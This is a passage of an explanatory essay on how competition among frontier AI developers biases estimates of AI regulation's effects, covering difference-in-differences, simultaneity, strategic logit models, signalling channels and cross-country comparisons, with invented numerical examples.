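# Estimating the effects of AI regulation when developers respond to their rivals

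## The effect of a rule when each developer watches the others

Policy evaluation tries to work out what a law changed, usually by comparing people or firms that the law covers with similar ones that it doesn't. This method can fail for rules on artificial intelligence because only a few companies, known as "frontier" developers, train the most capable general-purpose models, and each decides how fast to move partly by watching the others. A rule that binds one developer can therefore affect the others, which an analyst would want to use as an unaffected comparison group.

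Suppose a law makes one leading developer test its models for longer before release. That developer presumably tests more. Its rivals might also test more, because customers come to expect it or because they no longer have to rush to keep up. Or they might test less, because the slowed developer's customers are easier to win and a quick release is now more profitable. Both reactions are plausible in advance, and they push the industry's total effort in opposite directions. A plain comparison between the regulated developer and its rivals is a poor measure of the industry-wide effect, because the difference tends to look small when the rivals follow and large when they cut back.

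### Potential outcomes and the assumption of no interference

Statisticians define the effect of a rule in terms of *potential outcomes*, which are what a firm would do under a given assignment of the rule, whether or not that assignment occurs. Let Y(1) be the weeks of testing a developer would do under the rule and Y(0) the weeks it would do without it. The effect is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe both numbers for the same firm at the same time, so the analyst has to estimate the missing one, usually from a firm that the rule does not bind.

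The notation Y(1) and Y(0) relies on the strong assumption that a developer's behaviour depends on whether the rule binds that developer, but not on whether it binds anyone else. This assumption is called *no interference*. *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026) traces it to the statistician David Cox in 1958 and to Donald Rubin's later "stable unit treatment value assumption", which also requires that the treatment have no hidden variants. Vaccination is the standard case where no interference fails. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* explains that infections depend on one another, so one person's vaccination changes other people's risk.

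Once interference is possible, the analyst has to define each developer's potential outcomes separately for each combination of developers under the rule. With two developers, A and B, each has four potential outcomes, because the rule could cover neither, only A, only B, or both. With N developers, each has 2 to the power N potential outcomes, or 32 if there are five developers, and the analyst observes only one of them. The analyst also has to name the *estimand*, the exact quantity to be estimated, since "the effect of the rule" could now mean several things.

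Frontier AI looks like a hard case for the assumption. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, count only OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps xAI at the leading edge. Just behind them, open-source developers such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Meta keep releasing models that would have been at the frontier six months earlier, for a fraction of the training cost. So a leader that loses a few months to testing loses a good part of its lead. (Goldstein and Salib are writing about how fast rivals copy capabilities. Whether they copy safety practices anything like as fast is a separate empirical matter.)

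A rule on one developer can also affect another through the customers they share. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (Su and Yan, 2026) describes this problem at LinkedIn. Two employers in the same industry draw applications from overlapping sets of job seekers, so if an experiment puts the employers in different groups, the treatment of one also affects the other through the job seekers they share. Developers who sell similar models to the same businesses are in a similar position. This is an analogy and not a measurement of AI developers, but it shows why we can't assume that a rule applied only to developer A leaves developer B unaffected.

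### Two invented developers

A firm's *best response* is the choice that serves it best given what it expects its rivals to do. An *equilibrium* is a set of choices in which every firm is making a best response to the others, so none has a reason to change its choice.

Take two developers, A and B. Let s stand for safety effort, say weeks of testing before a release. The market and all its numbers are invented. The best responses are

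s_A = 2 + 0.5 s_B + r_A

s_B = 2 + 0.5 s_A + r_B

The 2 is the number of weeks a developer would test if its rival did no testing. The 0.5 is how many weeks it adds for each extra week its rival tests. The r is the direct effect of regulation, such as a penalty for too little testing, and is zero for a developer that no rule binds. Without any rule, both developers test for 4 weeks, since 2 plus half of 4 is 4.

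Now a regulator applies r = 3 to A alone. This is a *partial rule*, which binds only some of the competing developers, while a *universal rule* binds all of them. With B still at 4, A moves to 7. B responds by moving to 5.5, then A moves to 7.75 and B to 5.875. The steps keep shrinking until A is at 8 and B is at 6.

An analyst with before-and-after data on both developers would probably use *difference-in-differences*, which subtracts the change in the unregulated group from the change in the regulated group over the same period. A went up by 4 and B by 2, so the estimate is 2. But if the same rule applied to both developers, each would rise to 10, a gain of 6.

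Safety efforts in this market are *strategic complements*, meaning that when one firm increases its effort, its rival does too. They would be *strategic substitutes* if the rival responded by reducing its effort. Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer introduced the terms in *Multimarket Oligopoly* to work out when an aggressive move in one market helps or hurts a firm in another.

Make the efforts substitutes by changing the intercept to 6 and the slope to −0.5:

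s_A = 6 − 0.5 s_B + r_A

and likewise for B. Both developers again start at 4. Put r = 3 on A and it again ends at 8, but B drops to 2. Difference-in-differences now gives 4 − (−2) = 6, while the rule on both developers would take each of them only to 6, a gain of 2.

The analyst therefore finds an effect of 2 weeks in the market where a universal rule would add 6, and an effect of 6 weeks in the market where it would add 2. Someone using these estimates to choose where to extend the rule would pick the wrong market. They couldn't detect the mistake from A's own record, because A goes from 4 weeks to 8 in both markets.

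The problem is that subtracting B's change removes everything that happened to B, including the rule's effect on B. This happens even though the invented market exactly satisfies *parallel trends*, the assumption difference-in-differences normally relies on, which is that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule. If we add a common upward drift of one week, then with complements A ends at 9 and B at 7, and the estimate is still 2 because the method removes shared drift, as intended.

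*Difference-in-Differences in the Presence of Unknown Interference* (Mealli and Viviens, 2025) proves that if parallel trends holds and interference may take any form, difference-in-differences identifies the total effect on the treated group *minus* the spillover onto the control group, but neither one separately. An estimate of zero is therefore equally consistent with a rule that had no effect and a rule that changed every developer's behavior by the same large amount.

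Their worked example is New Jersey's 1992 minimum wage increase, from $4.25 to $5.05. David Card and Alan Krueger compared fast-food restaurants there with restaurants across the border in eastern Pennsylvania, where the minimum wage did not change. Average employment per restaurant rose by 0.59 full-time-equivalent workers in New Jersey, from 20.44 to 21.03, and fell by 2.16 in Pennsylvania, from 23.33 to 21.17. The difference between the two changes is 2.75 workers, and Card and Krueger concluded that the higher minimum wage had increased employment.

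Almost four-fifths of that 2.75 is the fall in Pennsylvania. If the regional economy alone caused the fall, New Jersey would have had the same fall without the higher wage, and the conclusion stands. But Mealli and Viviens point out that some Pennsylvania workers may have crossed the border for better pay, leaving restaurants at home short of staff. In that case, part of the measured gain in New Jersey is really a loss that the law caused in Pennsylvania. The data are even consistent with the law reducing employment in both states, and reducing it more in Pennsylvania.

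An analyst who knows the sign of the spillover can tell whether the estimate is too high or too low. It is too low if the spillover has the same sign as the main effect, as with the invented complements (2 against A's true 4), and too high if the spillover has the opposite sign, as with the substitutes (6 against 4). If the analyst is confident that the rule affected the regulated firm more than its rival, they can also be confident that the estimate has the right sign. Knowing these things is still not enough to estimate the effect of a universal rule.

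### The general formulas

The example is simple enough to solve for any slope b, as long as b lies between −1 and 1. (With a slope of 1 or more, each developer would answer the other's increase with one at least as large, and effort would climb without limit.) Write x_A and x_B for the two developers' changes from the no-rule equilibrium. The intercepts cancel. Under a partial rule on A,

x_A = b x_B + r and x_B = b x_A

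Substituting the second equation into the first gives x_A = b² x_A + r, so x_A = r/(1 − b²) and x_B = br/(1 − b²). The difference-in-differences estimate is x_A − x_B = r(1 − b)/(1 − b²), which simplifies to r/(1 + b). Under a universal rule, both developers change by the same x, so x = bx + r and x = r/(1 − b).

| Quantity | Formula | Complements, b = 0.5 | Substitutes, b = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
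| A's change with B held at its old choice | r | 3 | 3 |
| A's change under a partial rule on A | r/(1 − b²) | 4 | 4 |
| B's change under a partial rule on A | br/(1 − b²) | 2 | −2 |
| Difference-in-differences | r/(1 + b) | 2 | 6 |
| Each developer's change under a universal rule | r/(1 − b) | 6 | 2 |

The effect of a universal rule is (1 + b)/(1 − b) times the difference-in-differences estimate. This multiplier is 3 for the complements and one-third for the substitutes, and it equals 1 only when developers ignore each other. The conversion is easy if b is known, but b can't be inferred from the estimate alone.

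In the invented market, the analyst can divide B's change by A's and get 2/4, or 0.5, but this works only because both developers would have stayed at 4 without the rule. In real data, the analyst would need to know how much each company would have changed if no one had been regulated, which can't be observed once the rule arrives. Parallel trends doesn't help, because the assumption is only that these two unseen changes are equal, not that they are any particular size.

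Minton and Mulligan (2024), in *A Market Interpretation of Treatment Effects*, derive the same gap from price theory. They show that the effect of treating a whole market, minus the difference-in-differences estimate, equals the spillover from the treated onto the untreated plus the spillover that the untreated would have on the treated if the untreated were treated too. With the complements that is 6 − 2 = 2 + 2, and with the substitutes it is 2 − 6 = −2 − 2. In both cases, half of the gap is a spillover that has not happened yet, because nobody has regulated B.

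The paper's farming example shows a more serious error than the invented two-developer market does. Some farmers become more productive, total output rises, and the price falls for everybody. The more productive farmers now earn more than the others, so comparing the two groups shows a positive effect on revenue. But if buyers respond only weakly to price, making *every* farmer more productive lowers everyone's revenue, so the comparison gets the sign wrong. This cannot happen in the two-developer market while b stays between −1 and 1.

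Regulating only a small part of the market makes difference-in-differences a better measure of the effect on the regulated developers, but no more informative about the effect of regulating everyone. Minton and Mulligan make this point about small treated groups. Suppose eleven developers each respond to the average effort of the other ten, with the slope still at 0.5, and the rule again directly adds 3 to one developer's effort. That developer's effort rises by about 3.14 and each rival's by only 0.29, so the control group is nearly unaffected. Difference-in-differences gives 2.86, which is much closer than before to the regulated developer's actual increase. A universal rule would still raise each developer's effort by 6.

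Safety laws often set a minimum, whereas r only nudges developers. Suppose the law requires A to test for at least 7 weeks. With complements, A rises to 7 weeks and B to 5.5, so difference-in-differences gives an estimate of 1.5. With substitutes, B falls to 2.5 and the estimate is 4.5. Requiring 7 weeks of both developers would add exactly 3 weeks in either market, because the minimum is above what either developer would choose. The distortion is smaller than with the nudge, but the estimate is still half the universal effect with complements and one and a half times it with substitutes.

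Real developers won't respond linearly or identically to their rivals. A leader and a follower could even respond in opposite directions. *Information Games* (2026) models how much capacity firms build, not safety. In its model, a rival's expansion weakens a firm's incentive to expand when the firm's own appeal is smaller than that of its rivals and outside options combined, and strengthens it when the firm dominates. There may also be more than one equilibrium. Menzel (2025), in *Fixed-Population Causal Inference for Models of Equilibrium*, notes that potential outcomes then depend on which equilibrium the participants settle into, so even a complete list of who is regulated doesn't determine what each firm does.

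### Which effect answers which policy question

In the working paper *What Is a Causal Effect When Firms Interact?*, Maté (2026) argues that when firms interact, a treatment has a family of causal effects rather than a single one, even for a researcher with perfect data. The effects differ in what the researcher holds fixed. Each answers a different question, so none is more correct than the others. For AI rules, the questions are fairly easy to tell apart.

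The *direct effect* is the change in a regulated firm's choice when its rivals' choices are held fixed. In the example, it is 3. It is useful for estimating the immediate burden of compliance, or the effect of a rule in its first weeks, before competitors have had time to change their plans, but it is a poor guide to lasting effects.

A *spillover effect* is the change in one firm's choice caused by regulating another firm, such as B's rise of 2 with complements or its fall of 2 with substitutes. A government that can regulate only some of the world's developers needs this number to tell whether the rule's effect spreads to the others or the others undo part of it.

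An *equilibrium effect* is the change in a choice after all firms have adjusted to a rule and to one another, and it depends on which firms the rule binds. Under the partial rule, A's equilibrium effect is 4, which a regulator can use to predict what the company it supervises will end up doing. Under a universal rule, the effect is 6 or 2 for each developer. This effect is the relevant one for extending a state law to a whole country, or a national law to an international agreement.

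Adding the two developers' changes under the partial rule gives r/(1 − b), so total testing effort rises by 6 weeks with complements and by 2 weeks with substitutes. But the total may be the wrong measure of safety across the industry. If one carelessly tested model is enough to cause a disaster, safety depends on the least careful developer, and with substitutes the lower of the two developers' testing times falls from 4 weeks to 2. On that view the rule on A made the industry less safe, even though A doubled its testing and difference-in-differences gave a positive estimate of 6 weeks.

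Maté also gives a formula for any number of firms. Let W be a table of who influences whom, ρ the strength of influence, and β the direct effect. When only firm i receives the treatment, its equilibrium effect is β times the i-th diagonal entry of the matrix (I − ρW)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. The inverse adds up every round of reaction, as in the steps from 7 to 7.75 and on to 8. With two firms that respond only to each other, the formula reduces to r/(1 − b²).

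Feedback matters more when a market has fewer firms. In Maté's simulation of firms in a sparse network, with ρ at 0.4 and a direct effect of 1, the average equilibrium effect on a treated firm is 1.037, so ignoring feedback understates the effect by less than 4 percent. If two firms responded only to each other, with the same ρ and direct effect, the equilibrium effect would be 1/(1 − 0.16), or about 1.19. An industry with three or four leaders is much nearer to the two-firm case. These figures include only the feedback onto the treated firm, which is smaller than the difference between the effects of a partial and a universal rule.

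In the underlying literature, "direct effect" can include rivals' responses. Menzel uses it for the effect of changing one unit's treatment while everyone else's treatment stays the same but their behaviour can adjust. In the invented market, that effect is 4, not 3. Epidemiologists use the phrase similarly. *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes* sets out definitions by Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran in which the direct effect compares a vaccinated with an unvaccinated person at the same overall vaccination rate. *Information Games* uses a clearer term, the "frozen-rival" response, for the effect with rivals' choices held fixed.

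Which of these quantities to estimate depends on the decision. Menzel gives the example of a vaccine. A regulator deciding whether to approve it may reasonably look at the benefit to the individual patient, while an institution deciding whether to require it of all employees also has to count the infections it prevents among colleagues. A sound study designed for the approval decision can therefore give the wrong number for the mandate.

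Researchers have four main alternatives to the plain comparison. They can trace decisions inside a single company or country and test a causal claim against the sequence of events and reasons (*process tracing*). They can design studies that measure the effects on rivals. They can specify the developers' aims and constraints, estimate the parameters from data and predict behaviour under other rules (a *structural model*). Or they can use game theory to work out only which way choices move when a condition such as a penalty changes, without estimating anything (*comparative statics*). Advocates of these approaches disagree about how strongly AI developers respond to one another, whether estimated models predict the effects of regulation, and what existing studies of AI rules have identified.

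## Why ordinary regression goes wrong, and when it does not

The slope b is the number of weeks of testing a developer adds for each extra week its rival does. An analyst who knew b could convert a difference-in-differences estimate into the effect of a universal rule. The standard tool for estimating b is *regression*, which finds the line that best fits a set of data points. The analyst would plot A's testing against B's over a few hundred months, fit a line, and take its slope as the estimate of b.

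This fails even in the invented two-developer market, where everything is linear and the analyst measures both developers perfectly.

### Each developer's effort is both cause and effect

Take the market with complements, where the true slope is 0.5, and suppose no rule is in force. Each developer's testing now also varies for reasons of its own, say a late chip delivery or an alarming test result. Call these shocks e_A and e_B, and let them be independent of each other and equally variable. Then

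s_A = 2 + 0.5 s_B + e_A

s_B = 2 + 0.5 s_A + e_B

Regressing A's testing on B's gives a slope of 0.8. The error doesn't come from a small sample, because a million months of data would also give 0.8.

Suppose B tests for one week longer than usual in some month. If B had a shock, A responded with an extra half-week. If A had the shock, B's extra week is the response, so A must have added two weeks. The regression averages over both kinds of month, so its slope falls between 0.5 and 2.

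More exactly, let x_A and x_B be the two developers' deviations from their usual 4 weeks. Solving the two equations gives

x_A = (e_A + b e_B)/(1 − b²) and x_B = (e_B + b e_A)/(1 − b²)

The regression slope is the covariance of x_A and x_B divided by the variance of x_B, which equals 2b/(1 + b²), or 0.8 when b is 0.5. Econometricians call this problem *simultaneity*, which occurs when the explanatory variable is partly a result of the outcome.

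The error grows when the analyst uses the slope to calculate the universal effect. With b at 0.5, the multiplier (1 + b)/(1 − b) is 3, which correctly turns the difference-in-differences estimate of 2 weeks into a universal effect of 6 weeks. If the analyst uses 0.8 instead, the multiplier is 9 and the predicted effect is 18 weeks.

The regression slope has had the right sign so far, but it can have the wrong sign if the same events affect both developers. This seems likely, since AI developers buy similar chips and read the same news. In the earlier market with substitutes, the true slope is −0.5. If the two developers' shocks have a correlation of 0.8, the regression slope is exactly zero. If the correlation is 0.9, the slope is about +0.36, and the analyst wrongly concludes that the rivals follow each other, when each actually cuts back as the other does more.

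The usual remedy is to add control variables, which means comparing only months that are alike in chip prices, demand and so on. Controls for shared influences are useful, but even perfect controls only make the remaining shocks independent. The regression slope in this market is then −0.8, while the true response is −0.5.

Controlling for one developer's circumstances can even make the estimate worse. Suppose that, in the market with complements, the analyst has data on B that account for three-quarters of the variance in B's shocks. Controlling for them raises the estimate from 0.8 to 1.25, because it removes most of the variation that started with B, which the analyst needs, and leaves the variation that started with A. Equally good data on A's circumstances instead would lower the estimate to about 0.59. To reach the true value of 0.5, the analyst would need a complete record of everything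 other than B that moves A's testing, which no outsider has.

In 1993 the economist Charles Manski described a related difficulty in studying how people's behaviour depends on the average behaviour of their group. He called it the *reflection problem*, comparing the researcher to someone who sees a person and a mirror image move together but doesn't know enough optics to tell which moves the other. Suppose that in every market each developer tests for half the market's average time, plus one week for each point on an index of public alarm. The average is then two weeks per point. If developers instead ignored one another and tested for two weeks per point, both the average and each developer's own testing would be the same as before, so a researcher could not tell the two cases apart with any amount of such data. But a rule that directly added one week to every developer's testing would raise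 the average by two weeks in the first case, because developers also respond to one another, and by only one week in the second.

### When the choice is yes or no

Some decisions are yes-or-no, such as whether a developer releases a model early or keeps to its schedule. Analysts usually study these with a *logit* regression, which gives each case a score (a weighted sum of the explanatory variables) and converts it into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)).

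Political scientists have relied heavily on logits to study war. Signorino (1999), in *Strategic Interaction and the Statistical Analysis of International Conflict*, objected that their theories are mostly about states that anticipate one another, but the logits used to test them generally omit this anticipation. He proposed deriving the statistical model from the game between the states. Signorino (2003), in *Structure and Uncertainty in Discrete Choice Models*, explains how to do this. The researcher writes down who moves when and what each player wants, adds some source of randomness, works out the probability of each outcome, and fits those probabilities to the data.

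Signorino and Yilmaz describe the simplest such game in *Strategic Misspecification in Regression Models* (2003). An attacker decides whether to attack, and a defender, if attacked, decides whether to resist or capitulate. They note that market entry has the same structure, and so does an early release. Developer A chooses between releasing early and waiting. If A releases early, developer B either rushes out its own model to match or keeps to its schedule.

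The way to solve a game like this is to start with the last move. Let v be what B gains from matching, compared with not matching. B's choice also has a random part that neither A nor the analyst can see, and under the usual assumption about that randomness, the chance that B matches is

q = 1/(1 + e^(−v))

Now go back to A's decision. Waiting is worth 0 to A, leading alone is worth g, and being matched is worth m. A doesn't know what B will do, so A weighs the two outcomes by their chances, and an early release is worth (1 − q)g + qm. With the same kind of randomness in A's choice, the chance that A releases early is

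1/(1 + e^(−[(1 − q)g + qm]))

Since q is itself a logit formula, this is a logit with another logit inside it. A standard logit would instead put g, m and v side by side in the weighted sum, so that a rise in v always pushes A's score in the same direction. In the game, v matters only because it changes q. A higher q discourages A if A would rather lead alone, and encourages A if A would rather have company. (A developer might want company if it fears being the only one to take the blame for a hasty release.)

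The following table uses invented payoffs. A developer that prefers to lead alone has g = 3 and m = −1, and one that prefers to have company has g = −1 and m = 3.

| B's gain from matching (v) | Chance B matches an early release | Chance A releases early if it prefers to lead alone | Chance A releases early if it prefers company | Chance both release early if A prefers to lead alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
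| −2 | 0.12 | 0.93 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.93 | 0.33 |

Each kind of developer responds strongly to B's incentives. But if the data contain equal numbers of the two kinds, the average chance of an early release rises from 0.65 to 0.73 and then falls back to 0.65 as v increases. A standard logit then gives v a coefficient of zero, so the analyst concludes that A doesn't care what B will do.

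The last column matters when the data record only whether a race broke out. As B becomes more eager to match A, a race first becomes more likely, because B would join in, and then less likely, because A expects this and doesn't start one. A standard logit can't represent a probability that rises and then falls as one variable grows. Signorino and Yilmaz make the same point about data sets that record only "war" or "no war", which put a peaceful status quo and a capitulation in the same category.

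### What the simulations found

In a *Monte Carlo* test, researchers generate artificial data from a model they wrote themselves and check whether a method recovers that model. Signorino ran one on logit in 1999, using a simple crisis game. The estimates supported the wrong substantive conclusions, and the fitted probabilities could be far from the true ones.

Signorino and Yilmaz ran a similar test on their game of attack and resistance, using 2,000 artificial data sets of 2,000 observations each. The three explanatory variables were the attacker's payoff from capitulation, the attacker's payoff from war and the defender's payoff from war. They drew each variable uniformly from between −2 and 2 and set its true coefficient to 1. The statistical model derived from the game gave estimates centred on 1. The logit gave average coefficients of 0.49 on each of the attacker's two payoffs and 0.000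 on the defender's.

They had picked a favourable case for the logit. The outcome was the attacker's choice, which moves in only one direction as one of the three variables changes and the other two stay fixed. Even so, a researcher using the logit would have wrongly concluded that the attacker ignores the defender's incentives.

The zero coefficient is correct as an average, but it is misleading if read as the effect in each case. In these data the attacker preferred war to capitulation about as often as the reverse, so the defender's incentives encouraged attacks in about half of the cases and discouraged them in the other half. Signorino and Yilmaz show that the sign of this coefficient depends on which outcome the attackers prefer on average, so two researchers studying the same game in different samples could report opposite effects.

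They trace the error to missing variables. A smooth curve can be written as a constant, plus a straight-line term for each variable, plus squares, products and higher powers. Near the middle of their data, the attacker's true score is roughly half its payoff from capitulation, plus half its payoff from war, plus a quarter of the product of the defender's payoff and the difference between the attacker's two payoffs. A standard logit includes the first two terms but omits the product. This is called *omitted variable bias*, and because the omitted terms are built from the included variables, it usually distorts the coefficients on those too. More data doesn't fix the problem, but it disappears if the attacker ignores the defender's likely response, because then there is no anticipation to leave out.

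The strategic models have weaknesses too. Signorino shows that a researcher who specifies the game correctly can still get biased estimates by misjudging the source of the randomness. Players might make mistakes, know things about their own payoffs that their opponents don't, or understand each other perfectly while the analyst lacks data, and these assumptions generally lead to different probability formulas. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) proved that quantal response equilibrium, a closely related way of adding noise to games, can fit any pattern of behaviour in any simultaneous-move game without further assumptions. Signorino's games are sequential, so the proof doesn't cover them directly, but a good fit is still weak evidence that the analyst has the right game.

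### The same behaviour for different reasons

Suppose a researcher gets past all these obstacles and finds something close to random that makes A delay some releases and not others. The researcher can then compare B's behaviour after a delay with its behaviour after an on-time release. Bueno de Mesquita and Tyson (2020) argue in *The Commensurability Problem* that even this comparison may not measure the intended effect, because B may care about why A delayed.

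One party's behaviour can affect another directly or through what the other learns from it. If A delays, the market stays open for a while, so B is under less pressure to hurry. This is the direct channel. The delay might also mean that A has found a dangerous flaw, which B's similar model might share. This is the informational channel. The *commensurability problem* is the question of when a real research design measures the theoretical quantity the researcher wants.

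Their main example is protest. A large crowd disrupts a city, and it also shows the government how angry people are. Researchers often use the weather as a source of random variation, since more people turn out when it's sunny. But the government can see the weather too, and knows that a big crowd on a sunny day is weaker evidence of anger than the same crowd in the rain. So the effect of a larger crowd on a sunny day isn't the effect of an equally large increase caused by growing anger.

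Their protest model applies easily to developers. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that A has found a serious flaw. If it has, it always delays. If it hasn't, it delays only when delay would do it little harm, which is half the time. When A delays, B adds 1 week of testing because it is under less pressure to release, plus 3 weeks times the probability it now assigns to a flaw. When A releases on time, B knows there is no flaw and adds no testing.

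If B can't see whether delay was cheap for A, a delay raises B's estimate of the probability of a flaw from one-third to one-half, and B adds 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 weeks of testing. A researcher who can see the cost of delay and compares cheap periods with expensive ones will correctly find that each extra delay adds 2.5 weeks. Suppose B can see the cost too. In cheap periods A always delays, so B learns nothing from the delay and adds 1 + 1 = 2 weeks. In expensive periods A delays only if there is a flaw, so B adds 4 weeks a third of the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 4/3. B therefore adds two-thirds of a week more in cheap periods, while the probability of a delay is higher by two-thirds (1 instead of one-third). Each extra delay now appears to add 1 week instead of 2.5, although neither the developers nor A's delays have changed.

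Bueno de Mesquita and Tyson prove two general results. A design recovers the total of the two channels only if the responding party's relevant information is the behaviour itself, so that it sees the delay but not what caused it. If it can see the cause, the estimate equals the total only by coincidence. A design recovers the direct effect alone if the behaviour conveys no information in that setting and the two channels are additive. They would not be additive if, for instance, B made more use of the extra time when it was already worried about a flaw.

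Bueno de Mesquita and Tyson treat the total effect as the target and designs that reveal the cause as falling short of it. For a regulator it is often the other way round. When a law forces A to delay, B can read the law, and it learns little about whether A has found a flaw. The relevant number is then closer to 1 week, and estimates from voluntary delays, however well identified, would be too high. (A law can carry information of its own, for instance that B is likely to be next.)

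### Reading reactions from the order of events

When A and B influence each other at the same time, looking at who moved first might help. A *vector autoregression*, or VAR, regresses each side's current actions on both sides' past actions. Researchers have used it to study conflicts, trade wars and prices. Since B's testing last month can't be a response to A's testing this month, the method seems to avoid simultaneity.

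Klinenberg, Berman and Klor (2025), in *Timing is Everything*, show that ordinary regression goes wrong when the time between action and reaction varies. They assume that two sides take turns and that each responds only to the other's latest move, sometimes at once and sometimes after a wait. The data are recorded at fixed intervals, such as days. A zero for an interval can mean either that one side decided not to respond or that it hadn't responded yet.

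In their illustration, a researcher records the prices at two petrol stations four times a day. The busy managers each respond to the other's price change after zero, one, two or three quiet periods, with equal probability. At any given lag, only some of the observations contain a real response, and the rest pull the coefficient towards zero. If the true response were 0.5 and the four delays counted equally, the real responses would contribute no more than about 0.125 to each coefficient. Differences between the quick and slow responses also contribute, and they can do so in either direction, so the whole coefficient can have the wrong sign. The VAR also makes it look as if each station responds to several earlier prices, when it responds only to the last. A researcher could easily mistake this for a long cycle of retaliation.

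Klinenberg and colleagues recommend organising the data by action instead of by date, so that each row is a move and the next row is the reply. In their simulations, this method recovers the true reactions if the researcher can tell perfectly which zeros represent waiting and which represent decisions not to act. It can mislead if the researcher deletes real decisions or leaves waiting periods in.

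It would be hard to tell them apart among AI developers. If a rival publishes a stricter testing policy and a company does nothing for two quarters, it may have rejected the idea or may still be revising its own policy. Timing is also a poor guide to influence when developers act on what they expect rivals to do. In the release game, A waits because B would match its release, so B influences A before doing anything, and B's response never appears in the data.

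### Deriving the prediction first

Carrubba, Yuen and Zorn (*In Defense of Comparative Statics*, 2007) responded to Signorino by defending a simpler practice, in which the researcher works out from the game which way a choice should move when some condition changes, then tests that prediction with ordinary statistical methods. They hold that the logit is not the problem, as long as the researcher derives the prediction correctly.

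In the release game, B's keenness to match discourages A from releasing early when A prefers to lead alone and encourages A when A prefers company. The model therefore doesn't imply that A is generally less likely to release early when B is keener to match. An analyst who knows this can split the sample by A's preference, or add the product of v and (m − g) to the logit, and the effect that had averaged out to zero will show up with the right sign in both groups. This changes only the hypothesis, so the same software works, but the analyst has to know what A prefers or find a good proxy for it.

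Signorino answered in *On Formal Theory and Statistical Methods* (2007). He accepts that researchers can apply comparative statics to the equilibria of his models, and credits Carrubba and colleagues with the reminder, but he rejects their claim to have found a simpler method. He argues that their procedure takes as much work as anything he had proposed, and that their three estimators are ones he and his co-authors had already introduced. Carrubba, Yuen and Zorn replied the same year.

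So the dispute was more about whether testing a derived prediction is any easier, and who thought of it first, than about whether it can be tested. Both sides want the researcher to start from an explicit account of who responds to whom, and neither defends running a standard logit on a list of plausible variables and calling it a test of a strategic theory. Signorino and Yilmaz had already left room for a compromise in 2003, when they wrote that the theory and the statistical model should ideally have the same mathematical form but should *at least* agree on which relationships always run in one direction. An ordinary regression can meet that weaker standard, which is enough for testing the direction of an effect but not for predicting its size under an untried rule.

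None of this fixes the regression of A's testing on B's, because B's testing is partly a response to A. In Signorino's game, the explanatory variables are payoffs, which the players take as given. Deriving the right prediction helps only if the regression's explanatory variables are conditions that come from outside the market.

In the two-developer market, the rules themselves can be those conditions. If r_A and r_B, the direct effects of regulation on the two developers, vary over many periods for reasons unrelated to either developer's shocks, we can regress A's testing on both rules and leave out B's testing. The coefficients are 1/(1 − b²) on A's own rule and b/(1 − b²) on B's, or 4/3 and 2/3 in the market with complements. When r is 3, they give the partial-rule effects of 4 and 2 weeks, which add up to the universal rule's 6 weeks. Dividing the second coefficient by the first gives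 0.5, the true response that the regression on B's testing could not recover. But this method requires many separate changes in the rules, some of which bind only one developer, and it fails if legislators choose whom to regulate based on how much each developer was about to test anyway.

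## Comparing countries and companies, and tracing their decisions

Regressing testing on rules requires a long series of rule changes, but only a few governments have passed laws aimed at frontier AI. With so few cases, researchers usually compare them directly or study closely how the people in one case made their decisions. Direct comparison is again subject to interference, this time between countries as well as companies. Close study is less vulnerable to interference but rarely produces a numerical estimate.

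### Mill's methods and Galton's problem

In *A System of Logic* (1843), John Stuart Mill described the logic of comparing a few cases. His *method of agreement* is to take cases with the same outcome and look for the one circumstance they share. Suppose developers A, B and C differ in size, ownership and home country, but all came under a new rule and all lengthened their testing this year. If they have nothing else in common, the method implies that the rule caused the longer testing.

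Mill's *method of difference* compares two cases that have different outcomes but are alike in every circumstance except one, and treats that circumstance as the cause or a necessary part of it. Comparing a regulated country with a similar unregulated one applies this method. Levy's *Case Studies* lists the study of comparable cases and process tracing among the main case-study designs.

Mill didn't think his methods could settle a question about legislation. Using the example of whether protective tariffs make a country richer, he argued that two nations alike in every other respect would also have the same trade policy. Countries pass different laws because they differ in other ways, and those other differences may also explain the outcome.

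Both methods also need the cases to be independent. In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a study of several hundred societies, which showed that certain customs of marriage and descent tended to occur together. Francis Galton asked how many of these societies were separate cases, since some might have borrowed their customs from neighbours or inherited them from a common source. Social scientists now call this *Galton's problem*.

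Perhaps developer A lengthened its testing after an embarrassing failure, and developers B and C copied A. In that case, the rule had no effect, even though all three developers lengthened their testing.

Political scientists often encounter this problem in geographic data. In *Incorporating Space in Multimethod Research*, Harbers and Ingram point out that neighbouring places tend to have similar outcomes, and that this is not a coincidence. For an AI developer, the relevant neighbours are the companies competing for the same customers, wherever they are located.

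### One company in two markets

The obvious comparison for AI law is between the European Union, which has a broad AI Act, and the United States, which has no comparable federal law. Under the method of difference, the US is the untreated case, but many of the same companies sell in both places, so the Act may also affect what they do in the US.

Suppose a company would test each model for 4 weeks if left alone, and the EU requires at least 7 weeks for any model sold there. The table gives four possible outcomes, with invented numbers.

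| What happens after the EU law | Weeks of testing before EU release | Weeks before US release | EU minus US | Law's effect on US testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company sells one version everywhere | 7 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| The company makes a separate version for Europe | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| It makes a separate version, and the US relaxes its own rules to attract business | 7 | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| The company stays out of Europe | No release | 4 | None | 0 |

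In the first three rows, the law adds 3 weeks of testing in Europe, but the EU–US comparison gives 3 weeks only in the second row. It gives zero in the first row, where the law has the largest overall effect.

The first row is an example of the *Brussels effect*, a term from the legal scholar Anu Bradford for cases where companies adopt EU rules worldwide because running two versions of a product would cost more. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025), in *AI regulation*, give the example of Apple, which put USB-C connectors on iPhones everywhere from the iPhone 15 onwards after the EU required them in Europe. A researcher who compared new iPhones in Paris and Chicago would find identical connectors and an apparent effect of zero. (Comparing iPhones before and after the law has its own problem. Apple had already moved its laptops and most of its tablets to USB-C, so it might have switched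 phones eventually anyway.)

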